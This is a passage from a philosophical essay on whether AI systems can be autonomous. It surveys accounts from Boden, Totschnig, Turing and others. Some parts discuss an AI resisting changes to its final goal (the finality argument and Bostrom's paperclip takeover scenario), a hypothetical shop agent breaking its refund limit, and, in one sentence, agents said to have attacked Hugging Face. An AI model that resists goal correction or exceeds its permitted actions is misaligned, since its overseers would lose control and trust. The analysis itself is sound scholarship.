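- Endogenous goals arise within the system, through learning, problem solving or interaction with its surroundings.
- Exogenous goals come from outside, already formulated as goals, either from a designer or through a later command.

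If someone orders a household robot to fetch a cup, that goal is acquired and exogenous, meaning that someone else formulated it. If the robot then works out that it must open the cupboard, that goal is acquired but endogenous, because the robot formulated it. All built-in goals are exogenous.

Neither distinction matters for autonomy on their account. The Unix operating system acquires a goal whenever a user starts a new process, and most people would not call Unix autonomous. A program that generated goals at random would have endogenous ones, and they do not count it as autonomous either. They also doubt that any system has truly new goals. A goal either comes from outside or is a step towards a goal the system already has, so the system's initial structure somehow determines every goal it will ever have. They hold the same deterministic view of people, so requiring new goals for autonomy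 would exclude people too.

They instead require a choice among several top-level goals. A top-level goal is one the system can pursue independently of its other goals, whereas a subgoal exists only to serve another. In their view, someone deciding between an evening of television and a trip to the cinema makes an autonomous decision even if she had both options in mind long before, and she owns the goals even though she didn't create them.

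A chess program is not autonomous under this definition because it has a "one-track mind". It chooses among thousands of moves and may set itself subgoals, such as winning a pawn, but all of them serve the single goal of winning the game. Neither more skill nor a body would make it autonomous. Covrigaru and Lindsay imagine giving the program cameras, arms and batteries so that it can move pieces of any shape on a real board. They suspect that most people would still find it less autonomous than a fish.

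Some of the top-level goals must also be homeostatic, meaning that the system must maintain a condition rather than reach it once. In their example, a mother asks her son to wash the dishes in the sink, and the goal ends when the dishes are clean. A butler tells a maid to always keep clean dishes in the cupboard, and that goal never ends. Newell's definition does not quite fit the second case, because the maid still has her goal when the cupboard is full.

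All of this can be true of a deterministic system. Suppose a household robot has to keep its battery charged, keep the floor clean and answer the door. It scores each goal by urgency and pursues the one with the highest score. The robot selects among independent goals, some of them homeostatic, and a fixed formula determines every selection.

The account has two weaknesses. Unix itself comes close to meeting the goal requirements, since it divides its time among unrelated processes and keeps some conditions, such as free memory, within limits. To exclude it, Covrigaru and Lindsay have to rely on their other signs of autonomy, which include robustness in a changing environment, varied and fluid responses, selective attention and no need for further programming. The number of top-level goals also depends on how an observer describes the system. The household robot could be described as having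 a single goal, to keep a weighted sum of charge, cleanliness and promptness as high as possible, and it would then lack the several goals the account requires. This would not trouble Covrigaru and Lindsay much, because they hold that autonomy belongs to a description of a system and is "in the eye of the beholder". But anyone who wants to treat autonomy as a fact about the robot itself will need more than a count of its goals.

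### Where the control comes from

Margaret Boden's account, which Wheeler used to defend machine autonomy, concerns what controls a system's behaviour. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, began with two opposing intuitions. One is that a creature has little autonomy if its surroundings determine what it does. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, explained an ant's winding path as a series of simple reactions to obstacles, so the terrain seems to control such an ant. The other intuition came from researchers who built insect-like robots and thought that a robot carrying out a detailed internal plan was a mere puppet of whoever wrote the plan. Boden's three dimensions of control accommodate both intuitions.

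One dimension is how much a creature's response to a stimulus depends on inner mechanisms shaped by its past. Simon's ant reacts to the pebble in front of it, whereas a rat that has learned a maze turns left at a junction where an untrained rat might turn right. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* uses a similar idea, authenticity, in its philosophical model. An agent's actions are authentic if they stem from what it has experienced and learned as an individual. It is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, but not whether to shed hair. A single-celled organism is not authentic in this sense, because its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is.

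Another dimension is how far a system's controlling mechanisms were self-generated rather than imposed from outside. Boden describes simulated robots whose "brains", small artificial neural networks, evolve over many generations of variation and selection. If a robot has eyes and whiskers but does not need the whiskers for its task, its network may lose the whisker connections, and the units that served them may start to serve the eyes. The experimenters chose the task and the method of selection, but nobody designed that arrangement. Boden separates this dimension from the previous one because a designer could specify in advance exactly how experience will change a creature.

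The remaining dimension is how far the creature can reflect on its directing mechanisms and modify them selectively. Evolution changes a robot's network without the robot reflecting on it. For deliberate self-control, Boden looks to an older kind of AI, in which a program represents its plans explicitly and one level of the program can examine what happens at a lower one. She assumes only for the sake of argument that conscious deliberation is the core of human autonomy, noting that people often see unthinking spontaneity as a sign of freedom.

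A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. An evolved robot may have largely self-generated mechanisms but no ability to examine them, while a planning program may examine and revise its plans using methods its programmers wrote. Boden gives no formula for weighing one dimension against another, so a reader applying her account can confidently rank two systems only if one does at least as well as the other on every dimension. She also thinks many human choices, including one's own, resemble deterministic processes whose outcome nobody can learn without running them.

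Smithers (1997) set a stricter standard in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*. He complained that robotics used "autonomous" loosely, for things other terms already described better, and so lost an important concept. He argued that in biology, philosophy, ethics and law, the word means making one's own laws, which is more than regulating oneself. A thermostat regulates temperature by a law somebody gave it. To make its own law, a system would presumably have to decide for itself what to regulate and by what rule.

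Smithers had a practical reason for this demand. The places where people live and work have a stable large-scale structure, but their details change constantly and unpredictably. A robot there will often meet situations it has never experienced, and he argued that self-regulation alone would not let it deal with them effectively. The argument is plausible for rules about how to act. A robot that met a flooded corridor for the first time would do better if it could form a new rule than if it could only look up an existing one. But it could form the new rule to carry out a delivery its owner had ordered, so unfamiliar situations do not by themselves require a robot to have its own goals.

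### Whether an agent can change its final goal

Yamada holds that strong autonomy needs a "self modification function", which lets a system rebuild its standards of evaluation and even its goals. A system that rebuilds its standards needs some way to judge whether the new ones are better, and the obvious way is to use the standards it already has. This is the starting point of a three-step argument that a rational agent will never change its final goal, the goal that all its other goals ultimately serve. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls it the finality argument and attributes it to several writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro.

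1. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal makes the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. Therefore a rational agent will not change its final goal.

AI researchers often represent a final goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score. Let U be the agent's present utility function and V a proposed replacement. If the agent keeps U, it will follow the plan a_U, which has the highest expected score by U. If it switches, it will follow a_V, the best plan by V. It has not switched yet, so it judges both plans by U, and by the definition of a_U

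E[U(a_U)] ≥ E[U(a_V)].

Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips has enough wire for a million of them. If it changes its goal to making staples, it will use the wire for staples and produce no paper clips. Staples might be far more useful to everyone, but U does not measure usefulness. The inequality assumes that the switch affects only the machine's later choices. If a rival factory offered to make two million paper clips in return for the change, the machine would have a reason to accept.

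The argument inspires both fear and hope. In Bostrom's best-known scenario, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips turns the whole universe into them. A machine given the goal of serving humanity would pursue it just as relentlessly.

One objection is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders reply that evolution and society have left most people with a jumble of competing drives, so they never had a single final goal to change. A well-designed machine, they argue, need not have such competing drives. Another objection is that reconsidering one's aims is a mark of intelligence. Defenders reply that this projects a human trait onto machines. Totschnig finds some merit in both replies.

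Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world, partly because that understanding determines what the goals mean. If the paper-clip machine had used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it together, it would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire still counted as a paper clip. Steve Petersen, the philosopher who raised this problem, suggested that a technical specification of alloy, shape and size might avoid it. Totschnig answers that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. Someone who today received an instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would not know whether to abandon the instruction or work out what whoever wrote it would have wanted.

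Meanings can shift in this way, but the shift may not amount to autonomy. Defenders can say that the agent still has the same goal and now understands it better. Totschnig replies that if nobody can predict how the agent will interpret its instructions, it is for all practical purposes determining its own goal. That standard seems too easy to meet. A new employee who misunderstands "archive these files" and shreds them has done something her manager did not foresee, but she hasn't given herself a goal.

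Totschnig puts more weight on validity. In his view, an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He argues that this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

The best defence of the finality argument targets this step. An agent can know that people expect goals to have a justification without caring whether its own goal has one. If it does care, having a justified goal was already one of its final goals, and it has revised only a less basic one. If it does not care, it will make the same choices even after discovering that nothing justifies making paper clips. Totschnig would answer that such an agent has failed to understand what a goal is. But a person can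 understand the rules of bridge and have no wish to play. His argument needs a link between recognising a reason and being moved by it, which philosophers have disputed for centuries.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), Dennis, a computer scientist, replies to Totschnig and disagrees with both sides. She points out that no agent can have a perfect model of the world, since the model would have to be as complex as the world. Real systems also use shortcuts. One that is short of time may take the first action that is good enough, and one that avoids risk may turn down the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent could change its utility function by mistake, and occasionally on purpose. This counts against the finality argument's claim that an agent would never do so. It is weaker evidence that an agent can be autonomous, because an agent that changes its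 goal by mistake has not chosen the new one.

Dennis also doubts that autonomy requires a changeable final goal. She imagines a system whose highest aim is the good of humanity. It makes paper clips for a while, decides that the world has enough of them, and turns to something else. Its highest aim never changes, but many people would call it fully autonomous. She adds that, on some of Totschnig's own accounts of where values come from, even his fully autonomous agent might be unable to change its values once it had them.

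The finality argument is therefore sounder as a conditional claim than as a prediction. If an agent, human or artificial, has one explicit final goal and chooses consistently by it, it has good reason not to change that goal knowingly. This does not show that every intelligent machine will have such a goal and choose consistently by it. Totschnig accuses his opponents of modelling future AI on today's machines, when they should expect an intelligence as general as our own. Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher at Uppsala University, questions whether either picture is a good guide, because the discussion seems to him to assume that there is a right human self-image to project onto future AI.

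### The four test cases

Covrigaru and Lindsay judged the chess program themselves. Most of the other entries in the table come from applying each account to the four cases.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | No | No | Disputed: it can state a maxim, but may not act because the maxim is valid | Yes |
| Frankfurt and Dworkin | No: it has no desires to endorse | No | Disputed: it can write that it endorses a goal | Yes, though not in every action |
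| Covrigaru and Lindsay | No: it has only one goal | No: it has only one top-level goal | Depends on how many independent goals it has | Yes |
| Boden | Hardly any | Little in the classic version, more if it learned to score positions | Some on each dimension | A high degree |
| Smithers | No: it only regulates | No | Doubtful: its goals usually come from others | Yes |
| Totschnig | No | No | Not if its goal is fixed; he leaves the possibility open for a general AI | Yes, at least sometimes |

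The thermostat passed several tests of operational independence, but it is not autonomous in this sense because it does not choose the temperature it maintains. Neither is a classic chess program, however well it plays, because it does not choose the goal of winning.

A typical language-model agent receives one task from its user. In Covrigaru and Lindsay's terms, the task is an acquired, exogenous goal, and the steps the agent works out itself are subgoals. A user could instead give the agent several standing duties, such as answering enquiries, keeping a website up to date and watching for late payments, and let it decide which needs attention. The agent would then select among top-level goals, some of them homeostatic, even though its language model is the same. By this definition, autonomy can depend as much on how someone deploys a model as on the model itself.

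Frankfurt's test is harder to apply. An agent may write that it would rather be honest than agreeable, but this output expresses something like a second-order volition only if it reflects a preference that helps determine which tendency prevails when the two conflict. An experimenter could check part of this by comparing what the agent writes about its preferences with what it does in such cases. A match would not show that the agent has desires. Kant's test may be harder still, since *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* holds that self-governance in his sense requires some form of consciousness.

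The finality argument does not apply neatly to these agents either. Training adjusts a language model to score well on some measure, but the finished model does not normally use an explicit utility function to decide how to act. Its working goal is often a line of text that the next message can replace, so the goal is easy to change, though usually someone else changes it.

A healthy adult has the capacity for autonomy under every definition in the table, but does not always exercise it. The same person may pay her taxes out of fear of a fine, give in to a craving she wishes she didn't have, and on another day decide to change her career.

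## The claim that a rule-following system cannot be autonomous

The belief that a machine cannot govern itself because it follows rules is older than the electronic computer. Those who hold it usually also believe that humans write the rules and the machine adds nothing of its own. This is easy to accept for a thermostat, but machines that learn have made it harder to defend, and its defenders have restated it several times.

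### From Lovelace to Samuel

In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never completed. Ada Lovelace, who wrote the best-known account of it, said that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that she was describing one machine on the evidence she had. Her remark does not rule out that someone could build a machine that thinks for itself.

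The popular version, that a computer can only do what people tell it to do, goes further than Lovelace's sentence, which does not contain the word "only". Turing wrote that people cannot be certain of their own originality either, since their work may have grown from what their teachers taught them. He also reported that machines often surprised him. He argued that people who think this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

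The dispute resumed in 1960, when the journal *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the common opinion that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing machines score each possible move by a fixed formula. A learning machine also uses the record of past games to work out which formula would best have separated the wins from the losses.

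Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the best-known program of this kind. Samuel reported in 1959 that he gave it the rules of the game, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad. After eight or ten hours of play, such a program could outplay the person who wrote it. As Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, explains, it looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it found with a polynomial. In its simplest form, the score of a position p is

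S(p) = w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + … + wₙfₙ(p),

where each f measures a feature of the position and each w is the weight of that feature. Suppose one move wins a piece and another leaves the program with two extra moves to choose from next turn. If both features have a weight of 1, the moves score 1 and 2, and the program prefers the extra freedom. If experience raises the weight of a piece to 5, they score 5 and 2, and the program takes the piece. The line of code that picks the highest score is the same in both cases.

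Wiener concluded that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them. He conceded that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, the unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

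Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged version on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and repeats that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. He says any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thinks anyone who disagrees must believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

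Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than their tone suggests. Wiener's bottle factory does exactly what its owner ordered, so it shows that people can lose control of a machine that has no purpose of its own. Samuel could have accepted that without changing his mind. But his word "derived" is broad. If his program came to value a piece at five times an extra move, nobody had intended that ratio. Samuel had intended the program to win and had written a method for finding weights. The ratio was derived from his intentions in the sense that they helped to cause it, but he couldn't have stated it beforehand.

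In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He still endorsed that paper's conclusion that the danger of machines does not lie in "an independent will", so his position did not rest on the weakness of early computers.

### Autonomy as a word for people

Gransche, a recent defender of the claim, starts from the meaning of "autonomy". In *Normgiving Technology?*, he regards the word as a metaphor when engineers apply it to machines. On his account, autonomous people may take the laws they live by from tradition, but they can acknowledge a law as binding on them or reject it. A machine works by rules its designers set, which makes it heteronomous. He writes that no robot could judge a rule to be valid for all robots, itself included, and then decide to make an exception for itself today. He adds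 that a literally autonomous car would be of little use, because it could refuse to drive to Munich if it wanted a day off.

In 2014, Patrik Stensson and Anders Jansson similarly argued in the journal *Ergonomics* that autonomy implies qualities technology cannot have. In their view, an autonomous agent is beyond external control and has a right to be wrong, which rests on accountability and on an insightful understanding of real-life values.

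If a machine fails these conditions, it is not because it follows rules. Other people grant the right to be wrong, as a hospital grants discretion to a surgeon. Being beyond control cannot count for much on its own, since a lorry with failed brakes is also beyond control. The remaining conditions are understanding and accountability. Perhaps no machine can meet them, but anyone who thinks so needs an argument about understanding or accountability, beyond the fact that machines follow rules.

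Stensson and Jansson also worried that loose talk of autonomous technology blurs the responsibilities of the people who use it. The philosopher Battaglia, who also separates the moral sense of the word from the operational one, thinks this distinction supports the view that it is wrong to give machines authority over life and death, however advanced they become. Gransche doubts that people will stop using human terms for machines, because the habit is already too widespread. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that concepts such as autonomy are increasingly inadequate for AI, and would reconsider the terms themselves.

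The UK Ministry of Defence once distinguished autonomous systems from rule-following ones. Its 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft defined an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent and direction. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the ministry's definition as out of step with those of most other governments. In 2023 another Lords committee found that the government had no working definition of autonomous weapon systems, and the government replied that it did not intend to adopt one.

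The British contrast left some systems in neither category. A drone that has learned to recognise vehicles from a million photographs follows no predefined rules for recognising them, but it need not understand anyone's intent. The US Air Force Research Laboratory drew a different contrast, describing an automatic system as doing exactly what its program specifies and an autonomous one as having free will. Gransche objects that either "free will" is a metaphor for selecting among options, or the laboratory has accidentally compared machines with human beings.

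Schlienger (2025) argues in *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI* that supposedly autonomous machines run on written code and are therefore extensions of human cognition. University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do* reports that he compares the computer to a hammer, since the computer extends the brain as the hammer extends the hand. It adds that a human wrote every line of software code. This is no longer true of software in general, because language models now write code too. A more serious difficulty is that most of what a language model has learned is not in lines of code.

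### Three meanings of "rule"

The claim seems obvious partly because "rule" can mean three things: an instruction about conduct that a person has written, a law of nature, or a fixed step that one part of a machine carries out, such as adding two numbers.

The history of computing makes it easy to confuse instructions with operations. Turing introduced the digital computer by comparing it to a human computer, a clerk who does sums from a book of rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". In the machine, a stored table of instructions replaces the book, and a control unit carries them out in the right order. A tired clerk could skip a line, and she could also resign. The control unit can do neither, because its construction makes the next step happen. Programmers use the word "instruction" for both the rule a clerk follows and the operation a machine performs.

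Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Component operations resemble rules of conduct in that they often have an author, and laws of behaviour in that the part that performs them cannot disobey.

He used the distinction against an argument that people are not machines:

1. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct by which she regulated her life, she would be no better than a machine.
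2. There are no such rules.
3. Therefore people are not machines.

Turing accepted the second premise. A driver knows to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may light both at once, and no list of rules could cover every such case. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because something might be a machine without having complete rules of conduct. The same reasoning would show that Rex, a dog, is not a mammal, since he would be a mammal if he were a cat and he is not a cat. Turing called the mistake an undistributed middle, and logicians would now usually call it denying the antecedent. Language-model agents are a counterexample that Turing did not have, since they are certainly machines and their written instructions never cover every case.

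The argument becomes valid if "laws of behaviour" replaces "rules of conduct" throughout, given Turing's view that a thing is some sort of machine exactly when such laws regulate it. But the second premise then becomes very hard to support, because it denies that complete laws of human behaviour exist, and no amount of unsuccessful searching could show that. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that followed fixed rules to answer any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a new number.

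The case against machine autonomy starts from the reasonable thought that someone who follows another person's instructions in everything does not govern herself. It then applies this thought to computers because their parts perform fixed operations. But that step requires some reason to treat an operation in a part as an instruction to the whole.

### Who writes the rules of a language-model agent

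Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to answer its customers. The shop's manager writes a page of instructions in plain English, including "do not refund more than £50 without a manager's approval", and the agent receives this page along with each customer's message. Programmers wrote the agent's loop. Engineers at another company chose the training data and wrote the procedure that trained the model. Nobody wrote the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that largely determine its response to a message, because training set them.

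In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text, and an error measure L records how badly it does. The procedure then changes all the parameters, written together as θ, by a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old).

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. In later stages, the developers reward answers that people or other models judge good, sometimes using written guidelines. These guidelines are rules of conduct written by people, but training on them only gives the model a tendency to follow them, so it can still break them.

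The finished model consists of many simple calculations. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results. With inputs of 0.5 and 2 and parameters of 0.8 and −0.1, it computes

(0.5 × 0.8) + (2 × −0.1) = 0.2,

and passes the answer on, usually after some further fixed adjustment. The unit uses the same two parameters whether the agent is refusing a refund or composing a birthday message. Nothing in the sum refers to customers or money, and nobody could read off from it what the agent ought to do.

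The difference between an instruction and an operation is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose a customer tells a moving story and the agent refunds her £80. The agent has broken the shop's rule, though every multiplication inside the model was correct. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, which are possible only when a machine's output has a meaning. The refund resembles an error of conclusion, since the circuits have no fault.

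The shop could stop this by putting the limit into the loop, so that code rejects any request for a refund above £50. The limit would then be an operation, and the agent could not exceed it, whatever story it was told, although it might still issue two refunds of £40. The same words can therefore express an instruction in one part of the system and an operation in another. Turing drew a similar distinction when he imagined a machine that stores the sentence "Do your homework now" among its established facts. He treated such imperatives as expressions within the system, separate from its rules.

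Real agents break instructions too, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need faulty arithmetic to do it.

The table applies the three meanings to the test cases.

| | Do written instructions settle all its conduct? | Do fixed component operations produce its behaviour? | Does it obey the laws of nature throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | In effect, since its designer chose its one rule | Yes | Yes |
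| Chess program | Nearly, in the classic version; no, if it learned to score positions | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adult human | No | Disputed: it depends on whether nerve cells are components of this kind | Yes, unless something in thought or choice escapes them |

If "rule" means an instruction about conduct, the claim is plausible. A clerk who had to follow a rulebook in everything she did, at home as well as at work, would have neither goal autonomy nor self-legislation. But the claim then applies only to systems whose conduct people have specified in advance, much like those the EU's AI Act excludes from its definition of an AI system. Few of the systems that people now argue about when they discuss autonomy work this way.

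If "rule" means a law of nature, the claim applies to every AI system, but also to planets and dogs. People could then be autonomous only if they were partly exempt from such laws.

The claim is most interesting when the rules govern a system's component operations, because it then covers every digital computer without obviously covering people. It needs an explanation of why fixed steps in the parts should prevent the whole from being autonomous. Moor rejects one possible explanation, that a system that works by a formula makes no decisions. Samuel's program examined the available moves, evaluated them and chose one, which Moor calls a paradigm of decision-making. A human player could use the same polynomial, though much more slowly, and would still be deciding on her moves.

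Gransche has a different reason for denying that machines decide. He argues that a decision involves judging some options to be worth having, and that a machine does not prefer one state of the world to another. He may be right about present machines, but his objection is to their lack of preferences, so it would apply equally to an indifferent machine that had no formula. Moor did not claim that computers have preferences, and he thought they should never decide our basic goals and values. His reason was that people want computers to work for human ends, which is a reason to withhold that power from computers whether or not they could exercise it.

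### Whether training moves the rules one step back

The defender's best reply is that learning changes nothing important. Gransche argues that even if a system can change its own criteria by machine learning, it can do so only according to external rules and criteria for learning. On this view, the designer sets the rules for learning the criteria instead of setting the criteria directly, and the system is as heteronomous as before.

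It is possible to write this reply as a formula. Let T be the training procedure, D the data and r the random numbers with which the parameters began. Training produces the parameters θ = T(D, r). Given a text x, the model produces an output y = f(θ, x), and so

y = f(T(D, r), x).

People wrote T and f and selected D, and the shop and its customer supplied most of x. Every item in the formula came from outside except the random numbers, which hardly amount to a law the agent has given itself. On this view, Samuel was right that someone must have put in whatever comes out.

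Turing had considered the puzzle behind this reply: how can learning change a machine's rules if they are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it? He answered that those complete rules never change. Learning changes rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold only for a time, and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. The checkers program, for example, revises the value of a piece using a fixed method for adjusting the weights.

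The defender is right that learning does not free a machine from fixed rules. But those fixed rules are not instructions about conduct. The update formula contains nothing about refunds, just as a constitution can set out how a legislature passes laws without setting the speed limit. The training data do not supply instructions either, since the novelists and forum users whose sentences the model learned from were not giving it orders. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, so he found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

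A defender of the claim could concede that perhaps nobody wrote the rule by which the agent granted the refund. They could still argue that someone else's procedure shaped every standard by which the agent judges anything, including any standard it might use to revise the others. Its approval of a goal would then also come from that procedure. This argument is stronger than the one about rules, but it is a different argument, because it concerns where an agent's standards came from. It would apply equally to a creature that had no fixed rules but whose makers had shaped its tastes in some other way.

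Gransche also has a reply that does not depend on origins. He quotes the philosopher Christoph Hubig, who allows that a technical system may represent rules, including ones it has formed itself, and may even represent itself as having them. But according to Hubig, it does not represent itself as the one who accepts or rejects them. If so, the shop's agent can break the £50 rule without rejecting it, because to reject the rule it would have to take the rule to apply to it and set it aside for a reason. This fairly describes the refund, where the agent may simply have given way to a good story.

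A language model can easily write "this is a valid rule, but I will make an exception today", so the sentence is poor evidence of such a judgement. Better evidence would have to come from how the system works and how it behaves when its instructions conflict with its other tendencies. Hubig might turn out to be right about every machine anyone builds, but the reason would be what those machines fail to represent. The fixed arithmetic in their components does not show that this failure is inevitable.

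Manheim, who writes on AI policy, has remarked that if following instructions excludes autonomy, nothing may qualify. This goes too far if "instructions" has its ordinary meaning, because people follow some instructions, ignore others and spend much of the day without any. The remark is much harder to answer if the rules of learning also count as instructions. A child does not choose the processes by which she learns to speak or to tell a good reason from a bad one, and she will later use what she learned to decide which instructions to follow.

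## Whether a whole can be autonomous when its parts are not

A computer's fixed operations take place in its parts, but people who ask whether an AI system is autonomous are asking about the whole. The case against machine autonomy therefore includes a step that is easy to miss:

1. Every part of the system only carries out fixed operations, so no part is autonomous.
2. Therefore the system is not autonomous.

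Few people would dispute the first line, but the second follows only with a further premise, that a whole can be autonomous only if at least one of its parts is. On this premise, an autonomous person would need an autonomous part, that part would need an autonomous part of its own, and so on, until the series reached something with no parts. Someone who believes in an indivisible soul can accept this, but anyone else who accepts the premise must conclude that nothing is autonomous.

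### The fallacy of composition

The fallacy of composition is concluding that a whole has a property just because all its parts have it, or lacks one just because none of them do. For example, a novel can be long even if every sentence in it is short.

Some inferences of this form are sound. If every brick in a wall has mass, the wall has mass, and at everyday scales its mass is the sum

M = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

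If no part of a ring contains gold, the ring contains no gold. But a wall can weigh more than three kilograms even if every brick in it weighs less. And no single molecule in a cup of hot tea is hot, because temperature depends on the average energy of many molecules.

A whole can have some properties that none of its parts has. A single bird can't flock, but a group can, because flocking depends on how the birds interact. Gold content depends only on what the parts are made of, so an object whose parts contain no gold contains none either. Most definitions of autonomy concern how a system's states relate to one another and to its surroundings, as when a person has a desire they wish they didn't have. This suggests that autonomy is more like flocking, and that a system could be autonomous even if none of its parts is. A particular machine might still lack autonomy for other reasons.

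### Flocking without a leader

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer-graphics researcher, simulated a flock of birds with simple units that he called Boids. As Boden describes them, each Boid follows three rules:

- It keeps a minimum distance from other objects, including other Boids.
- It matches its velocity to the average velocity of the Boids near it.
- It moves towards what it perceives as the centre of the nearby group.

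If a Boid has two neighbours flying north, one at 8 metres per second and the other at 10, the velocity rule steers it towards flying north at 9. None of Reynolds's rules refers to the flock, but together they keep the group moving as a unit. When a real flock meets a tall building, it divides, flows around both sides and joins up again. No single bird divides or has the goal of putting the flock back together. Boden concludes that people must describe flocking at the level of the flock, even though processes at a lower level explain it. The simulation establishes that rules of this kind are enough to produce flocking, but not that real birds follow Reynolds's rules.

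Boids show that a whole can do things its parts do not, but they are poor evidence that a whole made of rule-following parts can be autonomous, because the flock is not autonomous either. It rejoins behind a building much as a river does behind a rock. The flock scores low on the three dimensions of control that Boden uses to measure autonomy. Each Boid reacts to its neighbours' current positions and speeds, not to anything it has learned. Reynolds supplied the rules, although he did not write the flock's behaviour into them. Neither a Boid nor the flock can examine or change those rules.

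Boden suggests how a system might build on such behaviour. If a creature can perceive a pattern a group has produced, the rules that govern its behaviour can include that pattern. A Boid that could see that the flock had split might turn back to join the larger group. In her view, the more levels of this kind a system has, the less directly its surroundings control it and the more autonomous it is.

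### Predicting a system from its beliefs and goals

Daniel Dennett's account of agency explains what a whole might have that its parts lack. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent. An observer works out what the system wants and what it ought to believe in its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever would best achieve its goals if those beliefs were true. A chess player who attacks her opponent's queen expects the opponent to move or defend it. She doesn't need to know anything about the opponent's nerve cells or, if the opponent is a computer, its circuits.

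*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) quotes Dennett's criterion that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system. Taking this stance means treating a system as having beliefs and goals. A system can meet the criterion even if none of its parts has a belief or a goal. For example, a chess player can want to save the queen even though none of the player's nerve cells has that goal.

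One objection is that the criterion is too easy to meet, since one can say a thermostat "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it to be warmer. Another is that it makes agency depend on the observer. List suggests treating the success of such explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself.

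Even so, an intentional system need not have chosen its goals. A clerk who does whatever his manager says is easy to predict from his beliefs and goals, even though his manager chose all of those goals. The intentional stance therefore gives more support to the claim that a mechanism can be an agent than to the claim that it can govern itself.

### Two explanations of one action

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, define an autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained both by its causes, whether in a nervous system or in circuits that run an algorithm, and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by its causes, because nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito thought about it first. A hiccup also has physical causes but no reasons. But if someone holds her breath to stop the hiccups, her behaviour has causes in her brain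 and a reason, which is that she has heard it might work.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hooker (2018) imagines a household robot whose owner knows its program well enough to deduce everything it will do. One day it leaves the dishes dirty. When the owner asks why, it answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic has told it to avoid water until it gets a protective coating. Hooker thinks the owner can reasonably regard the robot as an agent if she can routinely explain its behaviour by reasons like these. He contrasts this with the view he attributes to Dennett, that a machine becomes a candidate for agency only when it is too complex to explain mechanically. An advantage of Hooker's view is that a machine does not lose its agency when engineers come to understand it better.

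However, a machine's stated reasons, like a language model's statements about its preferences, need checking against its behavior. The owner could test the robot's explanation by having the coating applied. If the robot still avoids the dishes, rust was probably not the reason.

Hooker and Kim also require an agent's reasons to be coherent. They argue that a lie told just for convenience fails the same test as Kant's false promise. They infer that the liar's reasons contradict each other and so cannot explain what she did, which means her lie was not an autonomous action. On this view, every truly autonomous machine would be ethical.

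This step is hard to accept. A swindler who lies for money has a reason that any detective can understand, whether or not he could will that everyone act on it. To explain his behaviour, we have to report the reason he acted on, even if it doesn't justify what he did. We can reject this step and still hold that one piece of behaviour can have both causes and reasons. That leaves an older problem open, because the causes may still have settled everything before the agent considered any reasons. Hooker and Kim accept that their approach may not fully resolve this problem.

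### List's three conditions

List confronts that problem directly. He holds that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

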